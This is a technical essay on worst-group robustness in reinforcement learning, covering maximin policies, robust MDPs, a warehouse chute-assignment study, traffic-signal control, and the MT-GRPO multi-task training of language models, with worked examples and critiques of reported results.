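Suppose a robot must pass two junctions to leave a building, turning left or right at each. In buildings of group 1, turning left twice leads to the exit and any right turn ends the episode. In group 2, turning right twice leads to the exit and any left turn ends the episode. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and it cannot tell which group its building belongs to.

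If the policy turns left with probability $p$ at both junctions and does not remember its first turn, its returns in the two groups are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. It can guarantee at most 0.25, at $p = 1/2$. But a robot that flips a coin before it starts to decide whether to turn left at both junctions or right at both reaches the exit half the time in each group.

Using different probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the two junctions does not close the gap. The returns are then $p_1 p_2$ and $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Their product is $p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller return is at most ¼.

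Reweighting the groups cannot find the robust memoryless policy either. With weights $q_1$ and $q_2$, a policy that uses the same probability $p$ at both junctions has a weighted return of $q_1 p^2 + q_2 (1-p)^2$. This is convex in $p$, so its maximum is always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. With equal weights, the robust policy, $p = ½$, has the lowest weighted return. The maximin value is 0.25, but the adversary cannot push the best weighted return below 0.5, so the max and the min can no longer be swapped.

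Memory restores the swap in this example. A robot that reaches the second junction after turning left knows that it is in group 1, so it can turn left again. A robot that chooses its first turn at random and then repeats it does as well as the coin flip. A memoryless network could get the same benefit if it received a random number, drawn once per episode, as an extra input.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove a general version for policies that may randomise and use the full history. For each prior distribution over environments, there is a best value that a policy can achieve when it knows the prior. The lowest of these values over all priors equals the best guarantee against the worst environment. The priors correspond to the group weights. The theorem covers parity objectives, which are conditions on the states that recur forever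 and include reaching a target. In the corridor, a robot that knows the prior can reach the exit with probability $\max(q_1, q_2)$, which has a minimum of 0.5 when $q_1 = q_2$.

A policy with memory may be able to infer which group it is in. In Bordais and Raskin's example, a deck contains twice as many cards of one type as of the other, and the player may draw repeatedly before guessing which type is more common. A player who guesses without drawing can guarantee a success rate of only 50%. Guessing the type of a single drawn card succeeds 67% of the time in both groups, and following the majority of three draws succeeds 74% of the time. If drawing carries no penalty, the player can bring the success rate as close to 100% as they like by drawing more cards.

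This works only if the policy can observe something informative before it decides. In an example from *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), each of three actions reaches the target in only one of three environments. Without other information, a policy with one guess can guarantee only a one-in-three chance of reaching the target. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the policy always gets the same observation and so amounts to a distribution over action sequences, as in the coin flip. A single controller for all environments may also need infinite memory, as Raskin shows.

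### Neural policies

Even when groups share their dynamics, a neural network controls its occupancy measure only indirectly. Its parameters determine action probabilities, which then determine how often it visits each state. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) uses the term hidden convexity for problems that become convex after a change of variables like this one, from parameters to occupancy measure.

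Convexity in one description does not guarantee convexity in the other. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) gives an example in which a player's set of best responses is not convex in the space of policies, so blending the action probabilities of two equally good policies can produce a worse one.

Averaging a network's parameters has no worst-group guarantee either. In the corridor, let a single parameter θ set the probability of turning left to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The policy with θ = 5 turns left 99.3% of the time, and the policy with θ = −5 turns left 0.7% of the time. Drawing one of them at random gives each group a return of 0.49, but averaging their parameters gives θ = 0 and a return of 0.25.

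A small network can also create this gap even when the groups share their dynamics. Suppose that no turn ends the episode, and that group 1 rewards two left turns and group 2 rewards two right turns. A policy that can base its second turn on its first can guarantee 0.5. If the network is too limited to distinguish the states after a left turn from those after a right turn, the expected rewards in the two groups are again $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. The occupancy measures that the network can reach then form a non-convex subset of the full convex set.

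This weakens the low-regret premise in Corrado and colleagues' convergence theorem for their task-sampling method. They argue that online gradient descent satisfies the premise and is equivalent, in reinforcement learning, to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. But the regret bound requires convex losses, and a return gap is generally not convex in a network's parameters. The theorem still holds for any learner with low regret, but using REINFORCE does not establish that a learner has low regret.

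There is a guarantee that doesn't need convexity. Suppose that in every round the learner finds a policy $\pi_t$ whose weighted return is within ε of the best possible for the current weights. If the adversary's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R_q$, then

$$\min_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_t J_g(\pi_t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t q_t \cdot J(\pi_t) - \frac{R_q}{T} \;\ge\; \max_\pi \min_g J_g(\pi) - \varepsilon - \frac{R_q}{T}.$$

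The first step is the definition of regret, and the second holds because the best weighted return is never below the best worst-group return. The bound covers groups with different dynamics and also holds against the best mixture of policies. However, it is loose when ε is large, as it is for a network stuck far from the optimum. Zahavy and colleagues say that similar guarantees might hold for a deep network with enough capacity, but they make no claim about how efficiently it would find a near-best response.

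For any fixed weights, the best weighted return is also an upper limit on the worst-group return of every policy and every mixture. In principle, a developer can compare a trained policy with this limit to see how much it could still improve. In the corridor, equal weights give a limit of 0.5, so a memoryless policy that guarantees 0.25 would look improvable even though no memoryless policy guarantees more. If the developer estimates the limit by training another network, that network may not reach the best weighted return, which would make the estimate too low.

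Otherwise, gradient methods generally have only local guarantees. Under smoothness conditions, they approach a point where no small change to the parameters improves the objective to first order, but this point can be good or bad for the worst group. In the corridor, suppose training takes small gradient steps in $p$, using softmax weights computed from the current returns (proportional to $e^{-\eta J_g}$). For η above 2, $p = ½$ attracts nearby policies, because the weights change enough with the returns to push the policy back. For η below 2, any initial imbalance grows until the policy always turns the same way and one group's return falls to zero.

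### Policies that know the group

In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, the model does not receive group labels at test time, whereas the policy in multi-task reinforcement learning often does. Corrado and colleagues append a task label $g$ to the state, so the policy is $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. In the corridor, such a policy turns left in group 1 and right in group 2, so it always reaches the exit.

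With unlimited capacity, the policy can behave in each group as if it had a separate network $\pi_g$ for it. The weighted objective then splits into separate problems:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g q_g J_g(\pi) = \sum_g q_g \max_{\pi_g} J_g(\pi_g).$$

If the adversary gives every group a positive weight, the solution is to do as well as possible in each group, whatever the weights are and even if the dynamics differ. The same policy therefore maximises both the average return and the worst-group return.

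Weights still affect how quickly each group's policy learns. With separate networks and small, plain gradient steps, a group with a tenth of the weight takes ten times as long to make the same progress. An optimiser that rescales each network's gradients to a standard size would largely cancel this effect. Sampling a group more or less often also changes how much data its network receives.

Corrado and colleagues tested the effect of task sampling in a grid world with four navigation tasks of increasing path length. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.001 for every other step, and episodes last at most 15 steps. In one version, every task had its own networks, so learning one task could not help or hinder another. Over 50 random seeds, sampling more from the tasks with the largest return gaps still reached a high average success rate with less data than uniform sampling or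 the other schedules they tried. Since the tasks do not compete for capacity here, the benefit comes from giving hard tasks more data sooner.

In a further experiment with a shared network, every method solved all the tasks in fewer steps. So groups that share a network don't necessarily compete, but they can when capacity is short. Suppose group 2 needs twice as much capacity per point of return, so the network can achieve any returns between 0 and 1 that satisfy $J_1 + 2J_2 \le 2$. Maximising the average return gives group 1 a return of 1 and group 2 a return of 0.5, while maximising the worst-group return gives both groups 2/3.

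Fixed weights can't reliably select that second solution. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, every point on the trade-off line from (1, 0.5) to (0, 1) has the same weighted return, and any change in the weights moves the optimum to one end. A policy that knows the group but has too small a network can therefore have the same chasing problem as one that doesn't know the group.

Corrado and colleagues assume that the tasks matter equally, so they spread the shortfalls as evenly as possible when the policy cannot meet all its targets. If some tasks matter less, they suggest lowering the target returns for those tasks. In the example, targets of 1 for both groups lead to a return of 2/3 for each, but lowering group 2's target to 0.5 lets the policy meet both targets, with returns of 1 and 0.5.

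## Choosing the worst group at each step or for a whole episode

With worst-group return, each episode belongs to one group from start to finish. Many robust reinforcement learning methods guard against a stronger adversary that can pick a new group at every step.

Suppose an episode has two steps, and the policy cannot affect the rewards. The rewards are 0 and then 1 in group A, and 1 and then 0 in group B. If an adversary must pick one group for the whole episode, the return is 1 whichever group it picks. If it can pick again at each step, it chooses A first and B second, and the return is 0.

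If the groups differ only in their rewards $r_g$, then for any policy

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \min_g r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The two sides are equal if the same group has the lowest reward at every state and action the policy visits. Otherwise the stepwise value on the right is still a lower bound on the worst-group return, but maximising it can select a worse policy. If the example also offered a safe option with a reward of 0.3 per step in both groups, maximising the stepwise value would select it (0.6 against 0), and the worst-group return would fall from 1 to 0.6.

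The best policy also depends on whether the adversary sees the action before it picks an objective. In the earlier example from Park and colleagues, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. An adversary that sees the action can pick the objective on which either of the first two scores 0, so the best policy always takes the third and gets 1 per step. If the adversary has to pick first, an equal mixture of the first two actions guarantees an average of 1.5. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a shop ordering stock. An adversary that sees the order can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, although real customers do not know what the shop ordered.

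The difference can be larger when the groups have different dynamics. In the corridor from the last section, group 1 buildings require two left turns and group 2 buildings require two right turns.

| When the adversary picks the group | Best guaranteed chance of reaching the exit |
|---|---|
| Once, before the episode | 0.50 |
| At each junction, before the robot turns | 0.25 |
| At each junction, after the robot turns | 0 |

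The robot can infer from surviving the first turn which way to turn at the second junction only when it faces the first adversary. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that when the adversary commits to one model forever and only the long-run average reward counts, any learning algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps yields a robust-optimal policy.

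### What the extra pessimism buys

Reinforcement learning often relies on dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. This requires that the best action in a state not depend on what happened earlier, but it can depend on that when an adversary chooses the worst group for the whole episode. Suppose that at the second step, action x gives a reward of 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and action y does the reverse. If the first step gave a reward of 1 only in group B, x is better, because both groups then finish with a total of 1. If the first step gave a reward of 1 only in group A, y is better for the same reason. The best action therefore depends on the first step's reward, even though the state is the same in both cases.

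A stepwise adversary avoids this problem because, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains, it can minimise the value of each state independently. This requires the set of possible models to be rectangular, meaning that it is a product of separate sets, one for each state or one for each state-action pair. A list of groups is not normally rectangular. Making it rectangular requires adding every model that follows different groups in different states or state-action pairs. With two groups and ten state-action pairs, two models become 1,024. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) notes that using one set per state generally leads to less cautious policies than using one per state-action pair.

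*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that even approximating a given policy's worst-case return is NP-hard for an arbitrary set of transition probabilities. An efficient general algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an efficient method for one useful class of non-rectangular sets. The hardness result matters less when there are only a few groups, because a developer can run the policy in each group and take the lowest return.

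Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one, but if the groups share their dynamics and the problem is small, the linear programme from the last section solves the episode-level problem exactly. In that case the stepwise version isn't needed for tractability, but it is convenient because it turns the robust problem into an ordinary one with a pessimistic reward. The ordinary problem has a deterministic optimal policy, so training doesn't cycle between groups.

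### Assigning chutes in a warehouse

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) applies the stepwise approach to Amazon's sorting warehouses. Mobile robots carry packages to chutes, each of which serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, robots take its surplus packages to a recirculation chute, which sends them through the system again. The policy decides how many of the free chutes each destination gets. Its reward is −1 for each recirculating package and −2 for each newly assigned chute.

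The policy is based on Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each destination is a separate agent, and the joint Q-value is the sum of the agents' values, as in an earlier system by Shen, McClosky and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in Large-Scale Robotic Warehouse Sortation Centers*). An integer programme then finds the best joint action that uses no more chutes than are free.

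The groups are package-arrival patterns. Each gives the probability that a package has a given destination and arrives at a given time of day. Liu and colleagues formed 21 patterns from four years of data, grouped by week, and kept the total daily volume constant. The policy does not affect new arrivals, so the shift between patterns is exogenous. The policy affects its data only through the state of the warehouse, such as how many packages are recirculating.

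### Bellman error and worst-case reward

Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce the Bellman error, the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Liu and colleagues argue that applying group DRO directly, by minimising the squared Bellman error of the worst group, need not give the policy with the best worst-case reward.

A one-step example shows why. Suppose both actions are equally common in the data and the network does not know the group.

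| Action | Reward in group A | Reward in group B | Q-value with the smallest worst-group error | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The policy picks action 1 because its Q-value is higher, and earns a reward of 0 in group B. Action 2 would have guaranteed a reward of 3. Both groups have a mean squared error of 13, so group DRO doesn't give group B more weight, even though both actions earn less there. The problem is the choice of loss, because Bellman error measures how well the network predicts rewards, not how high they are. Corrado and colleagues avoid this problem by using the return gap as the loss.

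Liu and colleagues instead put the worst case inside the target. If $X$ stands for the arrivals and $P_g$ for the pattern of group $g$, their robust Bellman operator is

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = \min_g \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_g}[r(s,a;X)] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Applying the operator to two Q-functions adds the same worst-case reward to both, so that term cancels in their difference. The largest difference therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time, and repeated application converges to a single Q-function. In the example, this function gives the actions values of 0 and 3, and the policy correctly picks action 2.

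The minimum is inside the recursion, so this adversary can switch patterns at every step. It can combine the worst moments of all 21 weeks, even though a real day follows the pattern of only one. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the worst pattern changes within a simulated day, a figure that would indicate how much extra pessimism the switching adds.

Their proof also assumes that arrivals affect only the reward. An appendix explains that this assumption fails in the large warehouse, where arrivals also affect the next state. The exact operator for that case would let the adversary use one pattern for the reward and another for the transition. They call this intractable and use one pattern for both, with a reported error below 0.57%. This approximation is arguably the better model, since in reality a single pattern produces both effects.

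### Predicting the worst group

Finding the worst pattern by simulating all 21 at every step is slow. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 924 hours of training on a 64-processor machine. They replace the search with a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm that sees a description of the situation before it chooses. Training has two stages:

1. An existing policy runs the warehouse. At each step the bandit sees the state and the action, picks an arrival pattern (sometimes at random), and observes the reward. From this it learns to predict the reward under each pattern.
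2. The bandit's parameters are now frozen. A new policy trains from scratch, and at each step the simulator uses whichever pattern the bandit predicts will give the lowest reward for the chosen action.

Each step then needs one simulation instead of 21. The bandit learns only immediate rewards, though, so it can miss a pattern that lowers the reward only slightly now but leaves the warehouse in a worse state.

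Liu and colleagues also argue that the soft reweighting used in group DRO may perform badly here, because the data depend on the policy and so which groups do badly can change as the policy improves. They do not test this in the main text or appendices of their preprint. The argument is also incomplete, because the regret bound for the exponential update holds however the losses change. Reweighting might still react too slowly in practice, but only an experiment could establish that.

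The same objection does not apply to freezing the predictor, because the pattern with the lowest immediate reward for a given state and action depends on the warehouse, not on the policy. A perfect predictor would therefore never need updating. But a predictor trained on the states that the earlier policy visited may predict poorly in states that the new policy reaches.

### What the simulations found

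The small simulation has ten chutes, 20 destinations and nine arrival patterns, with 1,200 packages arriving every half hour for five hours. Liu and colleagues report recirculation rates averaged over the nine patterns.

| Training method | Recirculation rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% ± 2.35% |
| Robust, with a random pattern at each step | 1.56% ± 1.45% |
| Robust, with the predictor | 0.56% ± 0.18% |
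| Robust, with exhaustive search | 0.55% ± 0.13% |
| Separate policy for each pattern | 0.53% ± 0.14% |

The ordinary and robust policies all trained on the same nine patterns, so the improvement from 1.56% to 0.56% is good evidence that picking bad patterns works better than picking random ones. The predictor also did as well as exhaustive search, so freezing it did little harm in this small test. It needed less than 300 seconds of training, compared with at least 2,900 for exhaustive search.

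However, the nine patterns hardly conflict. According to the formula in the appendix, more than 99.8% of packages go to the first ten destinations under every pattern, and a package recirculates only if its destination has no chute. Giving each of those ten destinations one chute would therefore work well under all nine patterns, so the test cannot show how the method handles groups that need different allocations.

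The large simulation has 187 chutes, 120 destinations and 11-hour days, and the policy assigns chutes every five minutes. Averaged over the 21 patterns, the robust policy's recirculation rate was 80% lower than the ordinary policy's. Separate policies for each pattern achieved an 85% reduction. But the ordinary policy had trained only on data from Year 4, while the robust policy had trained on all four years. Averaging the appendix's results by year shows how much this matters:

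| Year of the test patterns | Number of patterns | Average reduction in recirculation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94% |
| 2 | 6 | 87% |
| 3 | 5 | 84% |
| 4 | 5 | 62% |

Year 4 is the fairest comparison, and 62% is still a large improvement, although throughput fell by 1.0% and 5.9% on two of the five patterns. It is surprising that the robust policy did so much better on the same data the ordinary policy trained on, which suggests that the ordinary policy was far from the best for those data. The main results do not include an ordinary policy trained on all four years, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from targeting the worst pattern and how much from more varied training data.

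The results are also inconsistent. The summary table gives an average reduction of 33.6% in recirculated packages, but the smallest reduction for any single pattern in the appendix is 36.7%, and the 21 figures there average 82%. For confidentiality, Liu and colleagues publish only improvements relative to the ordinary policy, so readers can't tell which pattern is worst for the robust policy or how badly the policy performs on it. All the results come from simulation.

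### Updating the adversary as the policy improves

Freezing the adversary is harder to justify when its objective depends on the policy. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) adapted the warehouse method to traffic signals on a simulated three-by-three grid. Every ten minutes, their adversary picks a mixture of eight traffic patterns to make vehicles wait as long as possible. Waiting times depend on the signal policy, so the worst mixture can change as the policy improves.

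This seems to have happened. Before robust training, pattern 7 had the longest average queue, at 105 vehicles. Afterwards it had the shortest, at 33, and pattern 5, which had improved the least, had the longest, at 51. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their frozen adversary reflects the weaknesses of the original controller. That controller had trained only on evenly spread traffic, so part of the improvement may again come from more varied data.

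A follow-up, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), lets the adversary keep learning alongside the controllers. This time the original controllers trained on all 11 traffic patterns. On a five-by-five grid, robust training shortened the longest average queue by 18% to 87%, depending on the learning algorithm. For two of the four algorithms, a different pattern had the longest queue afterwards. But the robust controllers started from the original ones and trained for another 1,000 episodes, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. The comparison is also with the original controllers, not with controllers trained against a frozen adversary, so the benefit of updating the adversary is unclear.

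### An adversary that perturbs beliefs

If an adversary can choose the worst group afresh at every step, the agent has no reason to use what it has learned about its group. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous car that always assumes the other driver is aggressive, whatever that driver has just done. The car waits until the road is clear and blocks the traffic behind it.

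Their alternative is the group distributionally robust Markov decision process (GDR-MDP). The environment draws a group $z$ at the start of each episode, then a task $m$ within that group, and keeps both fixed. The agent sees neither. It maintains a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each group, starts uniform, and changes by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The adversary cannot change the group, but at each step it can replace $b$ with a worse belief from a set $C_b$ of nearby beliefs:

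$$V(b,s) = \max_\pi \min_{\hat b \in C_b} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat b}\, \mathbb{E}_{m \mid z}\big[r_m(s,a) + \gamma V(b',s')\big].$$

Here $b'$ is the agent's next belief. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse in most detail, the adversary can change each group's probability by at most ξ. It chooses these changes separately for each belief, a form of rectangularity, so the recursion again converges.

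Suppose a risky action is worth 10 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, a safe action is worth 4 in both, and the adversary can shift the agent's belief by at most ξ = 0.2. If the agent starts out thinking the groups are equally likely, the adversary lowers the probability of group 1 from 0.5 to 0.3, so the risky action counts as 3 and the agent takes the safe one. If evidence later raises the agent's probability of group 1 to 0.7, the adversary can lower it only to 0.5, and the risky action counts as 5, which is more than the safe action's 4. If the adversary could instead choose the worst group outright, the risky action would always count as 0.

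This flexibility means losing the worst-group guarantee. If the agent is in group 2 but gives group 1 a probability of 0.95, the adversary can only reduce this to 0.75. The risky action is then valued at 7.5, although its actual reward will be zero.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same ξ, perturbing beliefs about groups lowers a policy's value by no more than perturbing beliefs about individual tasks. Suppose there are two equally likely groups, each with two equally likely tasks, and the policy's return is 10 on each task in group 1 and 0 on each task in group 2. With ξ = 0.2, the group-level adversary can lower the expected return from 5 to 3. The task-level adversary can lower it to 1 by cutting the probability of each task in group 1 from 0.25 to 0.05. The group-level value is higher because the adversary is weaker, so the higher value alone doesn't show that the policy will perform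 better.

The experiments test whether training is more stable and whether the policies are robust to mistaken beliefs. In a lunar-landing game, the groups differ in whether the left and right engines are swapped. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they differ in which of six joints has failed. In a football game, they differ in the types of player. Xu and colleagues ran each method five times. Their method reached a higher average return in training than the task-level version in all three environments, and the task-level version was unstable in the lunar-landing game and HalfCheetah.

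They then added errors to the belief updates at test time. In football and HalfCheetah, their method was more robust to these errors than both the task-level version and policies trained without an adversary. The lunar-landing results were less clear because they varied so much between runs. These comparisons use average return, so they show robustness to mistaken beliefs but not performance on the worst group.

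In HalfCheetah, enlarging the adversary's set by increasing ξ up to 0.2 made the policy more robust, but values of 0.25 and above easily destabilised training.

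## Measuring which group is worst during training

Adaptive reweighting needs a measure of how badly the policy is doing on each group. The training loss usually works in supervised learning, but it can be misleading in reinforcement learning, as Bellman error was in the last section. The loss that GRPO uses to train language models is an even worse measure.

### Why the GRPO loss cannot rank tasks

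For a prompt $x$ with $n$ sampled responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\, A_j,$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses and $A_j$ is the advantage of response $j$. (This leaves out the clipping and an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model.) The advantages are all zero whether every response is correct or every response is wrong, so a mastered task and a hopeless one look the same, and neither produces a gradient. Ramesh and colleagues, who built their Multi-Task GRPO method around this ambiguity, know of no earlier work that discusses it.

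The problem remains for prompts with mixed results. When the responses have just been sampled, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the objective is the average advantage, which is always zero. The value changes only after an update. If one response out of four is correct, and the update makes it 10% more likely and each wrong one 3% less likely, the objective rises to 0.056. This gives some indication of how far the policy moved, but not of how good it was. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* likewise explains that policy-gradient losses in general have the right gradient at the current parameters but do not measure performance.

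The size of the advantages is more informative, but it has the same symmetry. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.44 at both 5% and 95%, and zero at 0% and 100%. Their method, SEC, trains most on the categories where this number is highest, because the size of a policy gradient grows with the absolute advantage. This is a sensible way to look for prompts that teach the policy something now, but it can't identify the worst group, because a task at 5% gets the same value as one at 95%.

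### Weights driven by reward

Multi-Task GRPO (MT-GRPO) still trains the policy with the GRPO objective, but sets the task weights using the rewards. Ramesh and colleagues start from a constrained problem, which is to maximise the average reward over $m$ tasks while keeping the rewards of any two tasks within ε of each other. They relax it to

$$\max_\theta \min_q \; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g J_g(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{g=1}^m \Big|q_g - \frac{1}{m}\Big|.$$

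The last term penalises the adversary by ε for each unit of weight that it moves from one task to another, starting from equal weights. The adversary therefore benefits from moving a task's weight to the worst task only if the task's reward exceeds the worst task's reward by more than ε. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and ε = 0.2, the adversary moves only the first task's weight, and the weights become 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With ε = 0, all the weight goes to the third task.

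The algorithm builds on the strict case, ε = 0. Each task has a number $\xi_g$, and the weights are the softmax of these numbers. Each step changes them by gradient descent on the weighted reward:

$$\xi_g \leftarrow \xi_g - \beta\, q_g\Big(J_g(\theta) - \sum_j q_j J_j(\theta)\Big).$$

Tasks with rewards below the current weighted average gain weight, and the others lose it.

In an experiment with three tasks, this update on its own quickly raised the worst task's weight to almost one and kept it there until a different task became the worst. One task, Countdown, got almost no weight after the first few steps, and both the worst-task accuracy and the average accuracy were low. AdamW may have contributed to this collapse onto a single task. Ramesh and colleagues use it to update the $\xi_g$, and it rescales the steps, so a $\xi_g$ whose gradient keeps the same sign can move by up to about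 0.025 per step, however small the differences in reward are. After 100 such steps in opposite directions, two tasks that started with equal weights would have weights in a ratio of about 150 to 1.

### Adding a signal for improvement

A task with a low reward may already be improving quickly, in which case it needs less extra weight than one that has stalled. MT-GRPO therefore replaces the reward $J_g$ in the update with

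$$s_g = I_g + \lambda J_g,$$

where $I_g$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective from one policy update to the next, and λ sets how much the reward counts. Tasks with low $s_g$ gain weight.

Suppose task A has a reward of 0.2 and an improvement of 0.1, while task B has a reward of 0.3 and no improvement. With λ = 0.2, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.06, so B gains weight although its reward is higher. With λ = 1.2, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.36, so A gains weight. The order switches at λ = 1. Raising λ thus moves the method from favouring equal progress towards strict worst-task training.

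Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *FAMO*, a method for training one model on many tasks. At each step they look for the update that maximises the smallest relative improvement on any task, so a loss that falls from 2.0 to 1.8 counts the same as one that falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Computing this update exactly would require every task's gradient, so they instead track how each task's loss changes after an update and shift weight to the tasks whose loss fell least. Ramesh and colleagues use the absolute change instead. The GRPO objective starts at zero on fresh rollouts, so computing a relative change would mean dividing by zero.

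However, this means the improvement signal comes from the same objective that was rejected as a measure of performance. If a task's rollouts are all correct or all wrong, the objective is zero before and after the update, and so is $I_g$. Only the term $\lambda J_g$ then distinguishes the two cases.

### Prompts without a gradient

Choosing the right weights is not enough, because a task's share of the prompts can differ greatly from its share of the useful prompts. A prompt produces a gradient only if its rollouts have different rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $n$ rollouts, the probability of this is

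$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

The probability that a prompt's 8 rollouts include both successes and failures is 0.992 at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.337 at 5%. If two tasks have these success rates and equal group weights, the easier task supplies about 75% of these useful prompts. The policy therefore trains about three times as much on the easier task, even though the harder one needs more training.

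*DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models on mathematics, discards prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50% when this step was added to the system's other changes. The step does not restore the balance between tasks, because the replacement prompts again come mostly from the easier task.

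MT-GRPO's ratio-preserving sampler fills a quota for each task. Take the two tasks above with a batch of 256 prompts:

1. The sampler draws a target number of prompts for each task according to the weights, here about 128 each.
2. It generates three times as many prompts as the batch needs, and oversamples tasks that often fail to give a gradient. It multiplies each task's weight by one over the fraction of its prompts that recently gave a gradient, up to a maximum of 5. Here the harder task gets about 573 of the 768 prompts and the easier one gets 195.
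3. It discards the prompts without a gradient, which leaves about 193 for each task.
4. It keeps 128 from each task. If a task had fallen short, the sampler would have generated more prompts for it, up to a fixed number of rounds.

With 8 rollouts, the factor reaches its maximum of 5 when a task's success rate falls to about 2.75%. Below that rate, the first round no longer fully compensates for the missing gradients, and the sampler depends on the extra rounds.

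The quotas balance tasks, but not the prompts within a task. If half of a task's prompts have a success rate of 50% and the other half 1%, the harder half makes up only about 7% of the task's useful prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's filter for favouring prompts of medium difficulty, and instead gives hard prompts more rollouts. At a success rate of 5%, increasing the rollouts from 8 to 32 raises the chance of a gradient from 34% to 81%.

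### Experiments with MT-GRPO

In their first experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on three kinds of medium-difficulty puzzle. In Countdown, the model must find arithmetic that reaches a target number. Zebra is a logic puzzle with clues about houses and their owners. In ARC, the model must find the rule that connects example inputs and outputs. The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, nine tasks in total. In the third, they trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of mathematics, ARC, and questions about chemistry and physics.

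The baselines were GRPO and DAPO with equal task weights, and versions of each that chose tasks with SEC. The table shows worst-task accuracy, with MT-GRPO at the λ that gave the highest value.

| Experiment | GRPO | DAPO | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, 3B model | 30.3% | 52.6% | 58.8% (λ = 0.25) |
| Nine tasks, 3B model | about 30% | about 40% | 46.3% (λ = 1.2) |
| Mixed subjects, 7B model | 15.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% (λ = 0.2) |

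In the three-task experiment, Zebra was ahead of Countdown for about the first 50 steps and then fell behind. MT-GRPO then moved weight from Countdown to Zebra, while DAPO kept training heavily on Countdown, where further training gained little. MT-GRPO was about 10% slower per step than DAPO because of the extra sampling, but it reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO. After 80 hours, its average accuracy was also slightly higher, at 60.6% compared with 59.4%.

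The trade-off was clearer with nine tasks, where raising λ improved performance on the worst task but lowered the average. A small λ moved effort from easy tasks to hard ones, because the hard ones tended to improve more slowly. Ramesh and colleagues also trained on Countdown, Zebra and ARC one after another. The best combination of order and algorithm reached 41.1% on the worst task, and the model partly forgot earlier puzzles as it learned later ones.

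They also trained another 7B model, OLMo-3, on science questions from four fields. MT-GRPO reached 45.8% on the worst field, the highest of the methods they tried. This compares each method at its best training step. Several baselines got worse after their peak, so a comparison at the end of training would have favoured MT-GRPO even more.

The ablations suggest that the sampler matters at least as much as the adaptive weights. In the three-task experiment, adding only the adaptive weights to GRPO raised worst-task accuracy from 30.3% to 41.9%, but average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.9%. The average for the other two tasks therefore fell from about 63% to 45%, so the gap narrowed largely because the better tasks got worse. ARC had an average weight of 0.80 in that run but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts. The sampler with equal weights reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9%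 on average, beating DAPO on both.

Adding adaptive weights to the sampler therefore gained another 4.2 points on the worst task. It is hard to know how much of this gain is noise, because Ramesh and colleagues report GRPO's worst-task accuracy in this experiment as 30.3% in one comparison and 34.5% in another, also a 4.2-point difference.

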